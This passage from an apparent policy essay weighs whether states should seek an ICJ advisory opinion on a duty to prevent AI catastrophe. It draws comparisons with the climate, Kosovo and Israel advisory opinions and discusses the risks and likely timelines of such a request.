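The other main benefit would be to give treaty negotiators a common starting point. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the climate opinion is valuable partly because its legitimacy can build consensus and gradually shape binding law. That may be true, but the process is slow. *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case* (Tabak 2026) found that concrete policy advances had been limited nine months after the opinion. An opinion could make more difference for AI, because governments do not yet agree that they have any duty to prevent a catastrophe. If the Court held that they do, negotiators could concentrate on what the duty involves.

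The judges might also decide very little. Before the climate opinion, some lawyers feared that the Court would find only a duty to cooperate in negotiations. The British lawyer Philippe Sands had called a similar conclusion in the nuclear case "pretty catastrophic", as Verfassungsblog recalls. The climate judges went much further, but Islands Business' *Legal Analysis of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change Obligations* places their opinion in the context of five decades of treaty-making. For AI, the judges would have to extend a duty they have mostly applied to the environment. Columbia Law School's commentary suggests that the Court was able to reach a unanimous opinion on climate because it avoided the most controversial issues. It might reach unanimity on AI in the same way, and so leave out what governments most need to know.

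A request can also backfire. According to United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ*, Serbia was behind the 2008 question about Kosovo, which the General Assembly sent to the Court after the Security Council deadlocked. Serbia hoped the judges would find Kosovo's declaration of independence unlawful. In 2010 they held, by ten votes to four, that it had not violated international law. They did not decide whether Kosovo was a state, but its supporters treated the opinion as a victory. If the Court held that the duty of prevention does not cover software, AI companies and their governments would quote that for decades, whereas a claimant can at least argue now that the duty does cover it. This risk is the best reason for caution, and because of it, a question about precautions would be much safer than one about whether states may develop dangerous AI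 at all.

Advisory opinions are also slow. In March 2023, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on climate change, and the court delivered it in July 2025. The same month as the request, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. If the Assembly had also asked about AI that month and the court had taken as long, the opinion would have come nearly two years after the proposed pause was supposed to end.

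The Court can be faster, however. It took seven months to answer the General Assembly's question about Israel's wall, and ten to answer the one asked in December 2024 about Israel's duties towards UN agencies and aid. The Assembly had marked both as urgent. Neither case drew nearly as many participants as the climate case, and AP's *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026) reports that the Court is now busier than ever, so a year is perhaps the best that sponsors of an urgent AI request could hope for. Even a slow opinion would not necessarily be out of date, because a duty to assess a model before training it does not depend on which model is the most advanced.

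The campaign before the vote could easily take longer than the Court's proceedings. The students started the climate campaign in 2019. The dossier in the UN Secretariat's *Request by the General Assembly for an advisory opinion of the Court* (2023) records that Vanuatu's group formally submitted its draft on 1 March 2023, and the General Assembly adopted it four weeks later. At the pace of the whole climate effort, a group of states that began work on an AI question at the end of 2026 would get its answer in about 2033. They could save some time by borrowing from the climate request, but they would still have to find a government willing to lead, and so far none has come forward.
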